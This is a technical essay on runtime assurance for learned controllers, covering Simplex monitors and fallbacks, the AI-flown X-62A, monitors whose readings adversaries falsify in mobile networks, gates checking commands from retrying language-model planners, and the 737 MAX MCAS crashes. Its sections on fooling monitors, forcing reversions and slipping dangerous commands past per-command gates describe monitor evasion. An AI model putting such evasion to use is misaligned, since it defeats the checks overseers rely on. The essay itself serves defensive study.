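This is zero if the model is right. If damage makes the tilt grow 25% faster, *r* becomes 0.25x, whatever the controller commands. The monitor smooths this estimate with a filter and switches to the fallback if the result is too large. Under the usual rule, the fallback also takes over if the system is about to leave the recoverable set. The fallback is a robust controller, which cancels much of the damage's effect and keeps the remaining error within a known bound.

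Wang and colleagues simulated the pitching motion of an aircraft and introduced a failure at different moments in 5,000 runs. The estimate revealed the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of the runs. It did not reveal a failure whose effects varied 150 times a second, because the filter removed those effects. The usual rule would still trigger the switch in such a case, but later, and the aircraft would take longer to settle.

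The estimate also can't reveal faulty software, because it doesn't depend on whether the commands are sensible. When the team made the advanced controller issue random commands, the usual rule detected the problem after about 0.3 seconds.

This protection leaves RSimplex with a smaller recoverable set, because the fallback has to cope with the worst damage the designers allow for. If they allow for too much, there may be no recoverable states left. The proof also requires known bounds on the damage and a minimum time between failures. It excludes sensor and actuator failures, so it would not cover the stuck engines that NASA simulated for its moon rocket.

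### Learned controllers and foundation models behind the switch

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers trained to reduce communication by choosing both a command and how long to wait before the next one. A monitor predicts the angle of a pendulum or drone one step ahead and switches to the fallback before the angle at which the fallback would need more force than it has. That angle corresponds to a tilt of 2 in the balancing machine. The margin is 1.9 degrees for the pendulum and 9 degrees for a drone moving in two dimensions. In simulation, the learned controllers waited about 1.5 to 3.5 times as long between commands as a conventional method designed for the same purpose.

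Haroon and colleagues' proof that the fallback works does not hold for a drone flying in three dimensions at the time step they chose. They kept this case to see how the system would behave without the guarantee. In simulation, the learned controller flew the drone and the fallback never intervened. This is a good result for the learned controller, but it provides no evidence about whether the fallback works.

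*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Simplex with *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many newer robots. These models would serve as assistants that interpret camera images, draft specifications and suggest plans, and other software would check their output wherever a formal check is possible. While the machine is running, a learned controller would operate under a monitor, with a verified fallback ready to take over.

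This division of labour is sensible, but so far it is a research agenda without trials. The hardest problem is probably determining the state that the monitor has to check. The balancing machine's state is one number from one sensor, whereas a car's state includes whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian. If the monitor gets that judgement from the same model as the controller, one mistake can make both fail. Zheng and colleagues want components to report "unknown" when uncertain, but this helps only with errors that a component can detect.

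### ASTM F3269

ASTM published F3269, its runtime assurance standard, for uncrewed aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021 to cover aircraft systems more broadly. In its terms, the unverified software is a complex function and the fallback consists of one or more recovery functions. Developers can concentrate their evidence on the monitor, the switch, the recovery functions and the inputs these depend on.

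F3269 gives developers and regulators a common vocabulary and architecture, but it can't specify the recoverable set of a particular aircraft, and it doesn't settle how far a regulator will relax its requirements for the complex function. EASA's position is that a learned component gets no easier treatment because of the larger system around it. Under that position, Simplex would save much less verification work.

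### AI agents in a modified F-16

The US Air Force had more freedom than an airliner manufacturer when it used AI to fly a fighter jet. The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, the school and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began flying it with AI agents trained by machine learning. By September 2023, the agents were fighting practice dogfights against an F-16 piloted by a human. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes. The jets came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (1,900 km/h).

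A system of "safety trips" much older than the AI protected the aircraft. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the system dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits that keep the jet within a safe operating envelope. When the jet approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. The safety pilots can also disengage the AI themselves.

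Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. The balancing machine behaves the same way. With a threshold of 1.4, its tilt can rise to 1.93 before the fallback acts, and then falls slowly at first.

The team left the safety trips unchanged while it rewrote the software above them. Gray said every test flight counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16. Nobody could have re-verified 100,000 lines of changes to airliner standards in that time. The best practical argument for Simplex is that the team could revise the AI quickly without making the aircraft's safety depend on it.

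The flights provided little evidence that the fallback works, however, because they included no trials of it. Defense News reports that the two pilots on board never had to take over, and Kohler reports that they never used the safety switch during the dogfights. Even if the AI had stayed the same throughout, 21 flights without a takeover would show with 95% confidence only that pilots need to intervene on fewer than about 13% of flights. Engineers would need about 300 activations without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a switch works at least 99% of the time. The safety trips' record over more than two decades of other test flying is better evidence than the dogfights.

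The flights also took place under conditions that favoured recovery. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks only after the defensive ones had gone well. Such tests can also rely heavily on people. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for another proposed test of a neural network, calls for enough space between the aircraft for a safety pilot to recover, and for the pilots to take over and end the test if anything happens outside the foreseeable conditions. The Air Force hopes to apply what it learned from the X-62A to uncrewed aircraft, which have no pilot on board to take over.

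The early flights revealed some differences from simulation but no major problems, according to iConnect007's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*. Later tests have checked for such differences more closely. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes agents that learned to evade missiles in billions of simulated missions, and new algorithms that monitor whether the agents perform in flight as they did in simulation. RSimplex makes a similar comparison for the aircraft itself. Another X-62 campaign, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaching limits set by its user, according to Aerospace Testing International.

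### Pilots who tried to break the limits

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flight-tested a fallback on the same aircraft. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a human pilot acted as the untrusted controller and sometimes deliberately tried to break the limits. The limits covered acceleration, minimum and maximum altitude, the boundary of a permitted area, and combinations of these. The system kept the jet within them every time.

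The system, called Guardrails, blends the fallback in gradually. It continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, such as a return to level flight, and how close that manoeuvre would come to breaking a limit. In simplified form, the aircraft then receives the command

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup

Far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. As the margin shrinks, λ rises towards 1, where the backup manoeuvre completely replaces the pilot's command.

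For the balancing machine, let λ rise linearly from 0 at a tilt of 1 to 1 at a tilt of 2. If the untrusted controller pushes outwards at full strength, the blended push is (1 − λ) − 2λ, which equals 4 − 3x at tilt x. Then dx/dt = 4 − 2x, so the tilt approaches 2 more and more slowly and never passes it.

Blending avoids the disconcerting moment that Gray described and leaves the pilot some control near a limit. But it also lets the system spend a long time at the edge of the recoverable set, where a small delay or modelling error could push it outside. The calculation therefore needs a margin, as a trigger threshold does. The 14 scenarios are far better evidence about a fallback than 21 flights on which nobody needed one, although the scenarios covered only the limits and manoeuvres that the testers chose.

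## Learned control of mobile networks: when the monitor cannot trust its measurements

The pilots who tried to break the F-16's limits could make any stick input, but they could not alter the readings that the guardrails relied on. In a mobile network, some of the monitor's readings come from phones that the operator does not control.

A mobile network divides the area it covers into *cells*, and a base station in each cell connects phones by radio. Base stations can use fixed rules to allocate radio capacity and pass phones between cells, so they work without AI. O-RAN, an open architecture for this equipment, lets operators add control programs from other suppliers, and ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026) lists AI-enabled intelligence among its aims. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) explains that programs on the faster of O-RAN's two controllers use recent measurements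 from cells and phones to adjust the network every 10 milliseconds to 1 second.

Operators already use AI in their radio networks. *AI-RAN gets real* (Blackman, 2026) describes gains that the Australian operator Optus reports from its live network, and *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test* (Tomás, 2026) describes similar reports from AT&T and Verizon. The faster control loop issues commands several times a second, too often for a person to approve each one, so a Simplex arrangement with a monitor and a verified fallback is an obvious candidate for it. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) works out what such a monitor must be able to measure.

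### Readings from phones and readings from base stations

In Al-Eryani's model, the state of the network is the load in each cell, expressed as a deviation from its target. A deviation of 1 means overload. When a cell sheds load, that load moves to its neighbours. A learned program adjusts the loads, and the monitor switches control to the fallback when the loads leave a trigger region.

The monitor has two kinds of measurement channel. Some channels estimate a cell's load from reports that phones send, so anyone with enough phones in the cell can influence the estimates. Others are counters inside the base station, such as the share of radio capacity in use. Phones can change these counters by generating real traffic, but cannot forge the readings.

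The theorem covers an adversary who can make up to *q* channels report any value and can also influence the learned program. It assumes that the affected channels stay the same and that the base stations are sound.

### Why two sensors are not enough

Suppose three sensors read the load in one cell and at most one of them is false. If they read 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, the load is 0.2, because at least one of the two matching sensors must be right. If there are only two sensors and they read 0.2 and 0.9, either could be the false one. With a trigger threshold of 0.5, the monitor should revert at one of these loads but not the other, and more computing power would not help it choose.

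Engineers need at least 2*q* + 1 sensors to tolerate *q* false readings of a single quantity. With only 2*q* sensors, half could give one value and half another, and either half could be false. One more sensor ensures that the correct readings outnumber the false ones.

Sensors in a network measure different things, but they provide information about one another's cells because load moves between neighbours. A system is *observable* if a series of readings and the commands sent are enough to work out its full state. Al-Eryani proves that, with no measurement noise and no switching delay, the Simplex guarantee holds if and only if the network stays observable after any 2*q* channels are removed.

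If the condition holds, the monitor can recover the true loads and the usual Simplex proof applies. Otherwise, a safe course of events and an unsafe one can produce the same readings, and no monitor that uses only those readings can distinguish them. This impossibility result also holds with noise, but it assumes that the learned program can push the network into the hidden unsafe state. In a simulated ring of six cells, the program could do so when it controlled at least three cells, but not fewer.

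The theorem applies to monitors that leave the learned program running while the loads are inside the trigger region. Without that restriction, a monitor could always be safe by switching to the fallback at the slightest doubt.

### Measuring only what safety depends on

A monitor only has to determine whether the network is in danger, not its full state. If safety depends on one output, such as the load in a particular cell, it is enough that any 2*q* channels can be removed and the rest still determine that output. The table shows the effect of this weaker requirement in the six-cell ring, which has six channels based on phone reports and two base-station counters.

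| What must stay within its limit | False channels tolerated |
|---|---|
| The load in every cell | 1 |
| The load in one chosen cell | 2 |
| The loads in two cells on opposite sides of the ring | 2 |
| The loads in three cells, adjacent or alternating | 1 |
| The total load | 3 |

The improvement to three comes partly from accepting a weaker guarantee. The total can be normal while one cell is overloaded and another is nearly empty, so a limit on the total suits an energy-saving target better than protection against outages. The benefit also depends on the network's layout. A limit on the total raised the tolerable number of false channels in 78% of 32 simulated networks, but in none where the cells formed a one-way chain.

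Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, had already used a mathematically equivalent form of the output condition to show that a controller can keep a system safe while several states remain plausible. Al-Eryani's main addition is a proof that the condition is necessary for a switching monitor.

### Three counters that phones cannot forge

The general condition assumes that any channel could be false, but an operator knows in advance which readings come from phones. With three base-station counters in the ring, the monitor can tolerate two false channels under the general condition. If the analysis accounts for the fact that phones cannot forge the counters, the monitor can tolerate six, which is every phone-based channel in the model. The three counters are enough to determine all the loads, so the monitor can ignore the phone readings.

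This is the paper's most useful result for an operator, though the number three depends on where the counters are. Two counters on opposite sides of the ring are not enough, because their readings don't show which side carries the extra load. According to an optimisation later in the paper, two are enough if they are in neighbouring cells. Al-Eryani warns against generalising this to other layouts. The paper's main example has two badly placed counters, so it fails the paper's own design rule, as Al-Eryani acknowledges.

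Engineers also need an accurate way to check the condition. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from simulated data, an error of about 0.14% changed the calculated tolerance from one false channel to three. The exact test checks whether a channel responds at all to a hidden change, and a tiny modelling error can produce a calculated response too small to detect amid real noise. Requiring the response to exceed a minimum size returned the calculated tolerance to one.

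Comparing reports from several AI programs cannot replace trusted counters. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored each program by how well its reports matched what the others expected. The score of a program that was simply wrong fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when the underlying readings were false, all the programs' conclusions were reasonable given those readings, and no score fell below 0.48 while the network became overloaded.

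### Missed danger and needless reversion

If the readings fit both a safe state and a dangerous one, the monitor can keep the learned program running and risk missing the danger, or revert to unassisted operation and perhaps give up a healthy network's savings unnecessarily. Al-Eryani simulated five monitors with the same false readings and no noise.

| Monitor's rule | Step at which it reverted | Highest load deviation (overload at 1) |
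|---|---|---|
| Believe one plausible state, which the adversary can choose | Never | 52.9 |
| Find the best overall fit to all the readings | 14 | 0.77 |
| Revert as soon as plausible states disagree | 5 | 0.23 |
| Revert when any plausible state passes the threshold | 13 | 0.58 |
| The same rule, applied to out-of-date estimates | 18 | 18.5 |

The linear model does not cap load, so the figure of 52.9 has no physical meaning, but the crossing at 1 does. The best-fit monitor withstood this simulated attack, but one attack is little evidence that it would withstand others.

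Reverting when any plausible state passes the threshold is the best of these rules. The true state is always among the plausible ones, so the monitor can't miss a danger, and it doesn't revert over harmless disagreements. The monitor reconstructs the loads from a short series of past readings, and the last row shows that it reverts too late unless it projects those loads forward to the present.

Noise makes needless reversion more common. Let *v* be the largest total noise over the series of readings, and let γ measure how strongly the channels still respond to a change in the safety output after the worst removal of 2*q* of them. Two plausible values of the output can then differ by at most

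D = 2v/γ

Suppose the operator wants the learned program to keep running whenever the true deviation is below 0.2, and the monitor reverts at 0.3. D can then be at most 0.1, the difference between the two thresholds. In Al-Eryani's example γ is 0.913, so noise of 0.03 gives a D of about 0.07, which is within this limit. Noise of 0.1 gives a D of about 0.22, and the monitor may revert while the network is well within its limits. If γ is zero, D has no upper bound and the network could stay in fallback permanently.

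### A fallback that doesn't know which way to push

Al-Eryani describes safety under this rule as unconditional, but the proof shows only that the monitor reverts to the fallback in time. The fallback still has to recover the system, and a feedback controller also needs readings to do that.

Suppose the balancing machine from the Simplex example has two tilt sensors, which read +1.5 and −1.5. The monitor correctly switches to the fallback, because the machine is close to the limit of what the fallback can recover from. But the fallback has to push left for one reading and right for the other, and if it uses the false reading, it pushes the machine over.

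A fallback that works in every plausible state avoids this problem. Vigilent's full cooling is one example, because it needs no temperature readings. A network might similarly switch every cell to full capacity if its power supply and radio interference allowed it.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, tested the idea on a small drone that had to stay inside a square six metres wide. Their filter looks for the command closest to the intended one that is safe in every state consistent with the readings. If there is none, it commands the drone to stop and hover. They falsified one measurement in four ways. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square in three cases, and the new filter brought it back each time.

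But hovering also depends on measurements. These tests falsified a copy of the drone's position and velocity estimates, while the flight controller that moved the motors kept its own sound estimates. The experiment is good evidence that the filter works, but it doesn't show that the drone could hover if the flight controller's readings were false.

### Forcing the switch

Even the best monitor lets an adversary cause needless reversions. If it reverts whenever a plausible state looks dangerous, anyone who can make a state look dangerous can trigger the fallback at will. Al-Eryani considers this a good trade because a visible loss of performance replaces an invisible safety failure. That holds where the fallback is merely expensive, as in a cooling plant, but where reversion is itself risky, an adversary could do harm by triggering it repeatedly.

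An adversary with enough phones can attack without false readings, by creating real load that the phones report truthfully. No cryptographic check will detect this. Al-Eryani simulated such an attack in a model with individual calls and data sessions. The fallback kept the network within its limits when the adversary added up to two sessions per period, but not when it added five. In that case, the monitor measured the load accurately and was right to switch to the fallback, but the fallback was too weak for the extra load.

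### Whether the fallback must be stronger than the layer it replaces

Al-Eryani requires the fallback to have more authority than the learned controller, because otherwise it "cannot undo what that policy did". The balancing machine shows that this is stricter than necessary. If the fallback can push with strength *F*, the advanced controller with strength *A*, and the switch takes *d* seconds, the trigger threshold θ must satisfy

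θ < (F + A)e^(−d) − A

If both strengths are 1 and the delay is 0.2 seconds, the threshold can be as high as 0.64. At a threshold of 0.6, the tilt reaches at most 0.95 before the fallback acts, just below the recoverable limit of 1. The fallback then needs about 2.4 seconds to bring the tilt down to 0.5. A fallback as strong as the advanced controller works for any delay below ln 2, or about 0.69 seconds. A fallback with half that strength can still work if the delay is below about 0.4 seconds, but only with a lower threshold.

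Once the fallback takes over, it has to overcome the system's own tendency to drift away, starting from wherever the learned controller left it. It doesn't have to match the learned controller's strength, because that controller is no longer acting on the system. A formula in Al-Eryani's paper implies the same thing. A fallback can hold the network at the edge of overload if its authority is at least ρ − 1, where ρ is the factor by which an uncontrolled deviation grows at each step. In the slower of the two simulated networks, ρ is 1.08, so an authority of 0.08 is enough, however strong the learned controller is.

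More authority still helps because it allows a longer delay and a higher threshold, and leaves some reserve for outside disturbances such as the extra sessions.

### Replacing the learned component

In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ask when a Simplex safety argument still holds after the learned component is replaced. The component they consider tries again after a refusal, as planners based on language models do. They call it the *generator* and the check on its commands the *gate*.

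A common kind of gate tests each proposed command separately, for example with a learned critic or random simulations. Suppose such a gate admits 5% of dangerous commands, and its errors are independent. If the generator proposes ten dangerous commands, whether by design or by accident, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty, it is about 92%. The increase would be smaller if the gate's errors tended to occur together, but an engineer can't count on that.

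The remedy is to calculate the whole set of acceptable commands before considering any proposal. The gate identifies the states consistent with the readings, computes which commands are safe in all of them, and admits only those commands. Wan and colleagues prove that the risk of admitting an unsafe proposal stays low for every possible generator if and only if the set is unlikely to contain any unsafe command.

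Limiting actual harm takes two more things. The fallback and the definition of a safe command must be sound, and the generator must have no way round the gate. A rule that waives the check whenever the generator reports high confidence would be such a way round. If the set calculation itself is exact, then

probability of harm ≤ Γ + η

Here Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the gate's set of plausible states, and η is the risk that the design-time safety argument is wrong. Neither term depends on the generator, so engineers can replace it during operation without changing the bound.

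Γ covers the whole period of operation, which makes it a severe requirement for a fast control loop. A network that makes a decision every 100 milliseconds makes 864,000 a day. If engineers could show only that each decision carries a one-in-a-million risk of a wrong estimate, adding up those risks would bound the risk for a single day at 0.86, which is too high to be useful. The risk also grows with the number of quantities measured. If 13 quantities each have an independent 95% chance of lying within their estimated ranges, the chance that all 13 do is only 51%.

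### What ambiguity costs

Better calculation cannot make up for missing information. Wan and colleagues consider a command that is useful and safe in one state but unsafe in another. Let α be the chance that the gate's set contains an unsafe command in the dangerous state, β the chance that the gate refuses the useful command in the safe state, and δ how well the available information distinguishes the two states, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

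α + β + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0.3 and engineers accept an α of 5%, the gate must refuse the useful command at least 65% of the time, or at least 95% of the time if the states look identical. These probabilities express the same conflict between missed danger and needless reversion that Al-Eryani found.

An operator can avoid it by designing the system so that the dangerous state can't occur, or by using a different command that is safe in both states. Otherwise the gate has to switch to the fallback. The theorem assumes that the fallback works from there, and η includes any doubt about this. The balancing machine with contradictory sensors would therefore have a very large η.

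Wan and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, and their result covers a single gate. But a mobile network may run several learned programs that affect the same cells. Belter and Głąbowski (2026) point out in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* that individually acceptable decisions can still conflict through shared resources. In their review, they find no unified method for assuring such combinations. Existing tools mostly follow fixed rules, and some undo a change only after performance has fallen.

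### Untested on live networks

Neither theory has been tested on a live network. Al-Eryani's monitors ran on small simulated networks, and the method that reconstructs the loads has to try every combination of channels that might be false. With 40 channels, five of them false, there are 658,008 combinations, far too many to try in 10 milliseconds. The paper has a much faster method for checking a design before deployment, which took about three minutes for 500 cells, but it does not speed up the monitor. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) offers a faster calculation for linear systems, but real networks are nonlinear. The theorem also does not cover an adversary who keeps changing which channels are false.

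Delay is another unknown. In the O-RAN testbed of *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), applying a new setting took a median of 265 milliseconds, and the full loop took about seven seconds, mostly because the AI agents acted only every five seconds. A production network would use a different interface, so engineers would have to measure the delay again. In *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (2026), the fast loop leaves time only to compare a command with precomputed limits. Fuller monitoring runs afterwards and can alert an operator, but it can't stop the command. The set of plausible states and the set of safe commands would both be hard to compute within the fast loop.

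Operators' reports do not settle these questions. *AI-RAN cases start to stack (Telco Diary)* (Blackman, 2026) describes automated control at Rakuten Mobile and T-Mobile within limits that people set, but a limit on commands does not protect against false measurements. An operator could start testing without staging an attack by running a monitor in shadow mode, withholding the phone reports from it, and checking whether the base-station counters alone still reveal every overload.

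## The Boeing 737 MAX: switching off the software and trimming by hand

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a single faulty sensor on each aircraft. MCAS was conventional software that followed fixed rules and did not learn or adapt, but the case is useful because investigators documented both the software and its fallback in unusual detail. The fallback relied on the pilots to stop MCAS with two switches and trim the aircraft with a hand-turned wheel.

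### What MCAS added to the 737

Pilots control a 737's pitch, the angle of its nose, in two ways. They can push or pull the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail. For a lasting change, they tilt the whole horizontal stabiliser, the small wing that carries the elevators, until the aircraft holds its pitch with no force on the column. This is called *trimming*. Pilots normally trim with switches on the control wheel that drive an electric motor, but they can also turn a trim wheel in the cockpit by hand.

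The 737 MAX is a version of the older 737-800 with larger engines. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing responded by changing the aerodynamics and adding MCAS to an existing automatic trim system. When a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. Once the angle fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.

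MCAS at first covered only fairly high speeds. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. In the version that airlines received, a single activation could move the stabiliser by about 2.5 units in nine seconds, on a scale from 0 (nose down) to 17 (nose up). MCAS could trim well past the nose-down limit of the pilots' own switches, which the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020) gives as 3.85 units with the flaps up.

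### A limit that started afresh each time

The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on one without comparing its readings with the other's. On both accident flights, it used the left sensor.

NASA kept its rocket's adaptive gain within a fixed range, however often the gain changed. The limit on MCAS applied only to each activation separately. If the pilots used their trim switches and the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

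A small correction could therefore make the trim problem worse. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the first MCAS activation moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain trimmed nose-up for two seconds, which recovered only 0.2 units and allowed MCAS to activate again. A second full activation would have moved the stabiliser to about −0.2, close to the mechanical stop at −0.71.

### Flight 302

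The flight left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs it from the flight recorders. The table follows that report, except for two stabiliser positions, the 0.4 and the drift to 2.1, which come from *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary.

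| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser position (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left sensor's reading jumps, soon reaching 74.5°, while the right one stays near 15° | 5.6 |
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS activation, lasting nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for two seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | Second activation, which the captain cuts short by trimming nose-up for nine seconds | 0.4, then 2.3 |
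| 05:40:38 | The crew set the cut-out switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS issues a third command, but the stabiliser doesn't move | 2.3 |
| 05:41:49 | The first officer tries the hand wheel | Drifting from 2.3 towards 2.1 |
| 05:43:11 | Electric trim is on again, and the crew make two very short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth activation, lasting about five seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | The recordings end | About 1 |

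Thirty-eight seconds after MCAS first activated, the crew had used the cut-out switches to disconnect it from the stabiliser, so its third command had no effect. But the switches left the stabiliser where it was, 2.3 units further nose-down than before the first activation. To keep the aircraft level, the pilots had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg) for two and a half minutes.

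The cut-out switches also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, the quickest way to undo what MCAS had done. A crew that used them before fully countering MCAS was left with the stabiliser stuck in the wrong position. The captain's nine-second input had moved the stabiliser by about 1.9 units, or 0.21 units per second. At that rate, holding the trim switch for another 11 seconds would have brought it back to 4.6 units, and the crew could then have used the cut-out switches with the aircraft in trim. After the first accident, Boeing had issued a bulletin telling pilots that they could reverse the stabiliser's movement with electric trim. It also warned that the stabiliser could reach its nose-down limit unless they countered the inputs completely and used the cut-out switches.

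### A wheel that two people could not spare the hands to turn

With the power cut, only the hand wheel could move the stabiliser. The captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try it manually. The cockpit recorder picked up a click that sounded like the wheel's handle folding out. About five seconds later, the first officer said it wasn't working.

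The load on a stabiliser grows with the square of the airspeed. The crew had selected 238 knots, but by then the aircraft was doing at least 340, so the load was about twice what it would have been at the selected speed ((340/238)² ≈ 2.04). Investigators later tried the wheel on a test rig in Seattle. According to the result Magnis quotes in *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, a post on a pilots' forum, nobody could turn it with one hand, and turning it with two took 30 to 40 pounds (14 to 18 kg) of force. The rig could simulate a stabiliser only 1.5 units out of position, but the one on flight 302 was about 2.5 units out. The wheel on the aircraft was therefore stiffer than the one on the rig, but nobody has measured by how much.

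The first officer would also have had to let go of the column to turn the trim wheel with both hands, and the captain couldn't hold the nose up alone. The recorders show that the nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did. In Simplex terms, the aircraft was still in a safe state but had probably left the set of states from which this fallback could recover it.

Shortly after 05:43, the captain said that the pitch was not enough and then "put them up". A click followed that sounded like the cut-out switches being turned back on. The crew tried and failed to engage the autopilot, which would have kept MCAS inactive because MCAS worked only in manual flight. Their two brief trim inputs hardly moved the stabiliser, and five seconds after the second one MCAS activated for the last time. Within 3.5 seconds, the nose dropped from half a degree above the horizon to almost eight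 degrees below it. The aircraft was diving at more than 40 degrees and 500 knots (930 km/h) when the recordings ended.

### One sensor, several failures

Besides triggering MCAS, the broken sensor set off the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wing is about to stall, and the shaking lasted for almost the whole flight. The sensor also caused wrong airspeed and altitude readings on the captain's display. While the autopilot was briefly engaged, the sensor gave it a false minimum speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate.

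The sensor fault also stopped the automatic throttle from reducing power after take-off. The engines stayed near take-off thrust, and the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The French investigation agency BEA, which took part in the inquiry, concluded that this excess speed and the poor trim together made the forces on the column and the wheel unmanageable. The pilots could have pulled the throttles back by hand, but they didn't. The sensor fault was a common-cause failure, like the arcing probe on the X-15, because it created the need for the hand wheel and, through the throttle, helped make the wheel too stiff to turn.

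### The two Lion Air flights

Just over four months earlier, on 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 had crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft's left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS activated after the crew retracted the flaps, and they countered it with electric trim. They then extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS because it worked only with the flaps up. There is no sign that they knew extending the flaps would stop it. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every activation until the last few, which they only partly reversed.

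The same aircraft had flown the day before with the same fault and a different crew. That crew also countered several activations with electric trim, then noticed that the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down. The captain set the cut-out switches, put them back to normal, saw the problem return almost at once, then cut the power again and left it off. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

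The hand wheel can therefore work. These pilots had reversed the nose-down inputs before they cut the power, so they probably needed only small adjustments afterwards. The pilots of flight 302 cut the power sooner after the first activation and would have scored well on a test of how quickly pilots reach for the switches, but they had more of the nose-down input still to undo.

The successful reversion helped leave the fault undiagnosed. After landing, the captain reported airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light. But the defect entry was incomplete, according to a summary of the Indonesian investigators' *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019), and nobody fixed the fault before the next flight. Pilots could not identify MCAS in their reports because Boeing had not told them it existed. Even when a fallback works, someone still has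 to find out why the aircraft needed it, and here the paperwork recorded the symptoms but not the reversion.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't. It rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", on the grounds that pilots would deal with it. The NTSB lists the assumptions behind the rating:

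- Pilots would readily recognise the fault, and could counter it with the column without exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the column, for instance by trimming.
- If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure for it, which includes the cut-out switches.

Boeing drew these assumptions from FAA guidance and used them for all its models. It also tested them with pilots in a simulator, but the test moved the stabiliser directly, at the rate and for the time that MCAS would, without reproducing a failed sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the column grow heavy, but without the stick shaker, conflicting airspeeds and altitude warning that came first on the real flights.

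Boeing told the NTSB that the test was about the pilots' response, whatever the underlying cause. Leaving out the cause removed the most important information, because a fault that comes with a false stall warning is harder to diagnose than the same stabiliser movement alone. The pilots on the three flights responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

The rating also affected the design, because the severity of a hazard determines how strict the safety requirements are. Confidence in the fallback therefore lowered the standard that the software and its inputs had to meet. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it reviewed the rating, tested the change in a simulator and kept the rating at "major".

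### Changes assessed one at a time

The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities to review how it had certified the system. As quoted by Reuters, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function", and it criticised the lack of a single top-down assessment. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about what MCAS did to assess Boeing's proposals properly, and that Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf had faced "undue pressures".

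Investigators who assess each part separately could easily miss the danger behind this accident. MCAS extended an older trim system and was then changed to make larger movements at low speed. The stick shaker, automatic throttle and hand wheel were all familiar equipment. The danger came from an angle-of-attack sensor that affected almost all of them at once. The Ethiopian investigators list as a contributing factor that nobody had assessed how MCAS added to the other effects of a bad reading from that sensor.

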